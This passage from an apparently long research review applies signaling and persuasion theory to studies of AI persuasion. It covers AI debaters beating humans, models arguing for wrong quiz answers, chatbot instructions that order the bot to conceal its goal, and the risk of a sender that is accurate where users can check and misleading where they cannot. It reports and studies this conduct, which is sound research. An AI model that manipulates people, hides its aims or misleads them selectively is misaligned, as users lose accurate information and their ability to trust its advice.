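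The researchers also gave the models a hint whose number of intervals was impossible at the stated bias, to test whether they were working out the equilibrium or just following the hint. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been fitting a familiar formula to whatever number it was given.

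The researchers nearly missed this ability because of an error in their analysis. Their program estimated the receiver's action from the first number in each message. This worked when messages were plain numbers such as 0.62. But in the trials with hints, a model might write "Interval 7", which the program read as 7, or say that the state was between 0.51 and 0.74, which the program read as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium to six decimal places in 80 percent of its messages, but the program detected only two intervals and scored the model's information at 0.17.

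After the researchers interpreted each format separately, the score rose to 0.54, close to the 0.53 that theory predicts. They also compared the stated intervals directly with the correct ones, without a statistical estimate. The correction matters for the trials with hints, but the finding that models reveal too much comes from the plain numbers. A human receiver could make a similar mistake, since information in a message helps her only if she knows how to read it.

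### A sender that learns from its rewards

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study a sender that, unlike a language model, starts with no habits from training and learns only from its payoffs. The sender is a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every combination of state and message. After each round, it moves the relevant estimate towards the payoff it has just received. It usually sends messages with high estimates but sometimes tries one at random. The receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and chooses her best response.

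When the two sides want the same thing, the algorithm learns to communicate even if its first messages mean nothing. Calvano and colleagues prove that, in their baseline case, any stable outcome achieves at least 98 percent of the possible gain from communication. The algorithm's experimentation can prevent a perfect result, because the receiver knows that any message might be a random trial. She therefore responds cautiously, and the algorithm then exaggerates to compensate.

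With a biased sender, no outcome is stable. In the simulations, the algorithm typically uses one message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, each state has nearly its own message, but the messages keep changing meaning because in each state the algorithm gains by using the message for the next higher state. The receiver keeps up with these changes, so both players do better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

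That result depends heavily on the receiver keeping up with changes in the sender's code. A user who learned the code last month and didn't notice that the sender had since inflated it would estimate the state too high. Updates to a commercial AI system could put ordinary users in this position.

Both studies suggest that AI advice can contain more information than equilibrium theory predicts, although for different reasons. Neither study covers senders that want the same answer in every state, like the sender in the approval example.

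### When the receiver is also a model

Tests of open-ended persuasion often use a second language model as the receiver because doing so is much cheaper than recruiting people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, one model argues for a claim taken from human debates, and another gives its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The researchers ran 475 cases, with either one message or three rounds of conversation.

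DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive sender, raising the receiver's support by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o's averages were 0.06 and 0.62. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, rewarding it when the receiver's support increased. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, still far below DeepSeek-R1's.

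Changing the receiver had a larger effect than training the sender. Before training, the small model moved Mistral-7B, a receiver it had not trained against, by 1.34 points over three rounds. Training raised this to 1.67, which suggests that the small model learned more than how to persuade one particular model. But the 1.34-point shift before training mostly reflects how easy Mistral-7B was to persuade.

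The receiver in this study was a model, not a person. The 45 human participants only read transcripts and judged whether the model's beliefs had changed reasonably. The study also resembles Bayesian persuasion less than its framing suggests, because the sender writes its message after learning the state and is not bound by a rule announced beforehand.

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* tries to supply the missing rule in words. A seller might tell a buyer that if the car were bad, he would lie about it with 80 percent probability and otherwise admit it. The buyer can then calculate how much to trust the seller's praise. One version of the method spells out this calculation, and another makes the same case in everyday language.

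Given the probabilities and payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded the receiving models 98 percent of the time with the calculation and 83 percent with everyday language. A simple appeal succeeded 58 percent of the time, and classical rhetoric 56 percent. Training on about 1,700 successful examples raised the success rate of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from 51 to 95 percent when it used the calculation.

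A further test casts doubt on whether the receivers were mainly following the reasoning. The researchers replaced the correct calculation with an incorrect one, or with one that looked similar but had no bearing on the decision. Receivers that knew the theory of Bayesian persuasion accepted 80 percent of the time when given the correct calculation, 56 percent when given the incorrect one and 75 percent when given the irrelevant one. The irrelevant calculation was almost as persuasive as the correct one, although it gave a rational receiver no reason to accept.

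The pattern was similar when the sender used everyday language. Tripling the receiver's loss from accepting a bad offer reduced the sender's success rate only from 58 to 50 percent, although a rational receiver would have needed much stronger evidence.

The study's 25 human judges, all AI researchers, compared messages in pairs and preferred the Bayesian ones 63 percent of the time. Some said the calculations gave a sense of authority even when they had not fully checked them. The judges were rating messages, though, and had no decision of their own at stake.

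Model receivers can also be poor stand-ins for the rational players in the theory. *Information Bargaining* checked five language models against published results in 62 settings and found that only two matched those results well enough to use in its experiments. Tests between models are useful for comparing senders under identical conditions, but they cannot establish how much those senders would persuade a person.

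### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, they measured how far a text conversation moved people's agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. Participants didn't know whether their partner was an AI or a person.

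| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human persuaders who faced the AI included about the top tenth of the 1,154 people who started the tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They spent about eight paid hours researching the issues, and the best persuaders in their group won prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

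For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching raised their average effect by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

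Limiting the speed and length of the AI's messages had a much clearer effect. The AI normally averaged 294 words per message and responded in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to an average of 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points. The test changed speed and length together, so it cannot separate their effects. It shows that the AI's lead depended on at least one of them, and that better phrasing alone was not enough to produce it.

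In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. A donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a survey answer, but it was only a small part of a payment participants had just received.

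Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. They also gave participants in the donation experiment a new bonus after about four and a half months, and found that the earlier persuasion had no detectable effect on how much participants donated. Neither result shows what repeated conversations would do.

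### New facts or just more of them

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, tested eight prompting strategies in more than 91,000 conversations and checked 466,769 claims made by the AI systems. The most effective prompt told the system to provide facts and evidence, ahead of prompts based on psychological techniques. Personalising messages added little. Persuasion by facts sounds like the harmless case in the theory, in which a receiver learns something and decides better, and Stafford takes this view of the study in *Language models are persuasive*.

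Stafford also reports that the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. However, inaccurate claims did not themselves make the models more persuasive, and neither did instructions to disregard the truth. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of making as strong a case as possible. A listener who expects facts may get less reliable ones from the systems best able to persuade her.

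The 2026 experiments suggest the same conclusion. Across 13 groups of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Slowing and shortening the AI's messages also lowered listeners' ratings by about 12 points each for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, roughly twice the drop for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

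These results fit receivers who treat claims as new evidence but cannot tell which ones are true. They would also fit receivers who overlook how the sender selected the claims. The AI had instructions to argue for one side, and it could choose from far more facts than it used. Milgrom's buyer would be less impressed by 37 favourable claims if she thought the AI could have found 37 for almost any policy. The experiments didn't measure whether receivers discounted the claims for this reason.

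Another possibility is correlation neglect, in which participants treat the claims as independent evidence even though many may rest on the same source or argument. None of these trials tested for it. A suitable trial would keep the number of claims fixed, vary how many separate sources they came from, and tell only some participants about the overlap.

A rough calculation suggests that people do not count every claim at full value. Suppose each claim is weak evidence that multiplies the odds in a policy's favour by 1.1. If 37 such claims were independent, they would multiply the odds by 34 and take someone from 50 to 97 percent sure. The AI moved agreement by about 14 points. This comparison cannot rule out correlation neglect, because agreement with a policy is not a probability and people may judge many claims irrelevant, but it makes the extreme version in the theory look unlikely here.

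The number of claims also does not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies they made between four and five after coaching. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the debaters, who may have chosen stronger claims or used them better. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between several reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim might add something, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

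### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

In cheap-talk theory, a receiver's best protection is to know what the sender wants. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure on 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They picked policies on which AI had been fairly persuasive before, and told participants that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy.

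Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in a group that saw no label, and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same notice together with the chatbot's instructions. These included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal.

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 percent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The label also gave no information about the sender's payoff, which is what matters in the theory.

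All participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot. The instructions also revealed which side it was on, its method, and its attempt to hide its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested these elements only together, so the order to conceal the goal may have caused much of the drop. People who saw the instructions found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more, but they didn't leave early and wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label.

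This result fits a model in which people usually make too little allowance for one-sided selection of facts, and make more when something draws their attention to it. But the smaller shift is not necessarily more accurate. If the chatbot's facts were true and important, some people may have dismissed evidence that should have changed their minds. The remaining shift of 6.3 points also does not show that people were still being fooled.

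Such a disclosure also has to be true. A deployer could publish harmless instructions and run different ones, just as a promoter can claim to be an honest adviser. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Questions with right answers

Most trials of AI persuasion use policy questions, which have no known correct answers, so they cannot show whether the people persuaded decided better or worse. Researchers also assigned the positions the systems argued for, so the size of a shift in opinion does not show how often a commercial chatbot tries to change people's views. Two groups of researchers avoided the first problem by using questions with known answers.

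In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, some chatted with another person who earned money for persuading them, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader argued for the right answer or the wrong one with equal probability. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

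Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 89 percent of the time when it argued for the correct one and 46 percent of the time when it argued for a wrong one. The figures for human persuaders were 85 and 35 percent. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, those who talked to Claude did better when it argued for correct answers and worse when it argued for wrong ones.

Since each question had two options, these rates imply that people were right about 71 percent of the time overall with Claude and 75 percent with a human persuader. Accuracy was lower with Claude because its advantage over human persuaders was small when arguing for the right answer and larger when arguing for the wrong one. This difference in accuracy is closer than a shift in opinion to the average loss that the theory studies, but it depends on the persuader arguing for the wrong answer half the time. If both kinds of persuader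 had argued for the right answer on three quarters of the questions, people would have been right 80 percent of the time with either.

A quiz taker who knew that the persuader's side was random could have protected herself by ignoring the recommendation and considering only arguments she could judge for herself. The recommendation alone gave no information about which answer was correct. Claude's influence did decline over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

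*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people learn to judge an AI adviser. Students answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation.

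The table gives the share of students who switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, this was a question they felt unsure about, and the AI was right about half the time. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI was always wrong.

| Fifth question | Feedback on earlier answers | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
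|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference. Students could not learn how its messages related to the truth, which a receiver must know for the guarantee to hold. With feedback, they relied on a bad adviser much less, but still too much. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the receiver can choose the opposite answer.

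Feedback also made students more vulnerable to an adviser with a good record. After being right four times, the AI argued against a correct answer that the student was sure of. Of the students who had received feedback, 67 percent gave up the correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had received none. The students with feedback had good reason to trust the AI. Jones and colleagues had chosen the first four questions so that each student was confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two, so a student with feedback had seen the AI get all four questions right and had been wrong on two of them herself.

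Conversation was much more persuasive than a bare recommendation. In the third experiment, 42 percent of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation with the AI, compared with 17 percent after a message that only named the AI's answer. The AI's arguments for false answers therefore reduced students' accuracy, although the researchers had picked questions on which accuracy could only fall.

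Despite these results, listening to the AI improved students' accuracy on average in the first experiment, where the AI was right slightly more than half the time. They went from 50 percent correct on the five questions to about 56 percent. They could also recognise the truth to some extent when they knew something about a subject. In their first conversations, which were about questions they felt sure of, 84 percent accepted the AI's answer when it disagreed with them and was right, compared with 57 percent when it disagreed and was wrong. This difference disappeared on the questions they were least sure of, which are the ones people are most likely to ask an AI about.

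Stafford expects people to stop trusting AI systems that prove unreliable. The students did so when somebody told them the right answers, but even then they could not tell whether the AI had made mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them, and they rated the two explanations almost equally. The difference affects what a receiver should do next. If an adviser makes honest mistakes, its record on one subject may be a poor guide to its reliability on another. A sender with a motive could be accurate where users can check and misleading where they cannot, and its record would look as good as an honest adviser's.
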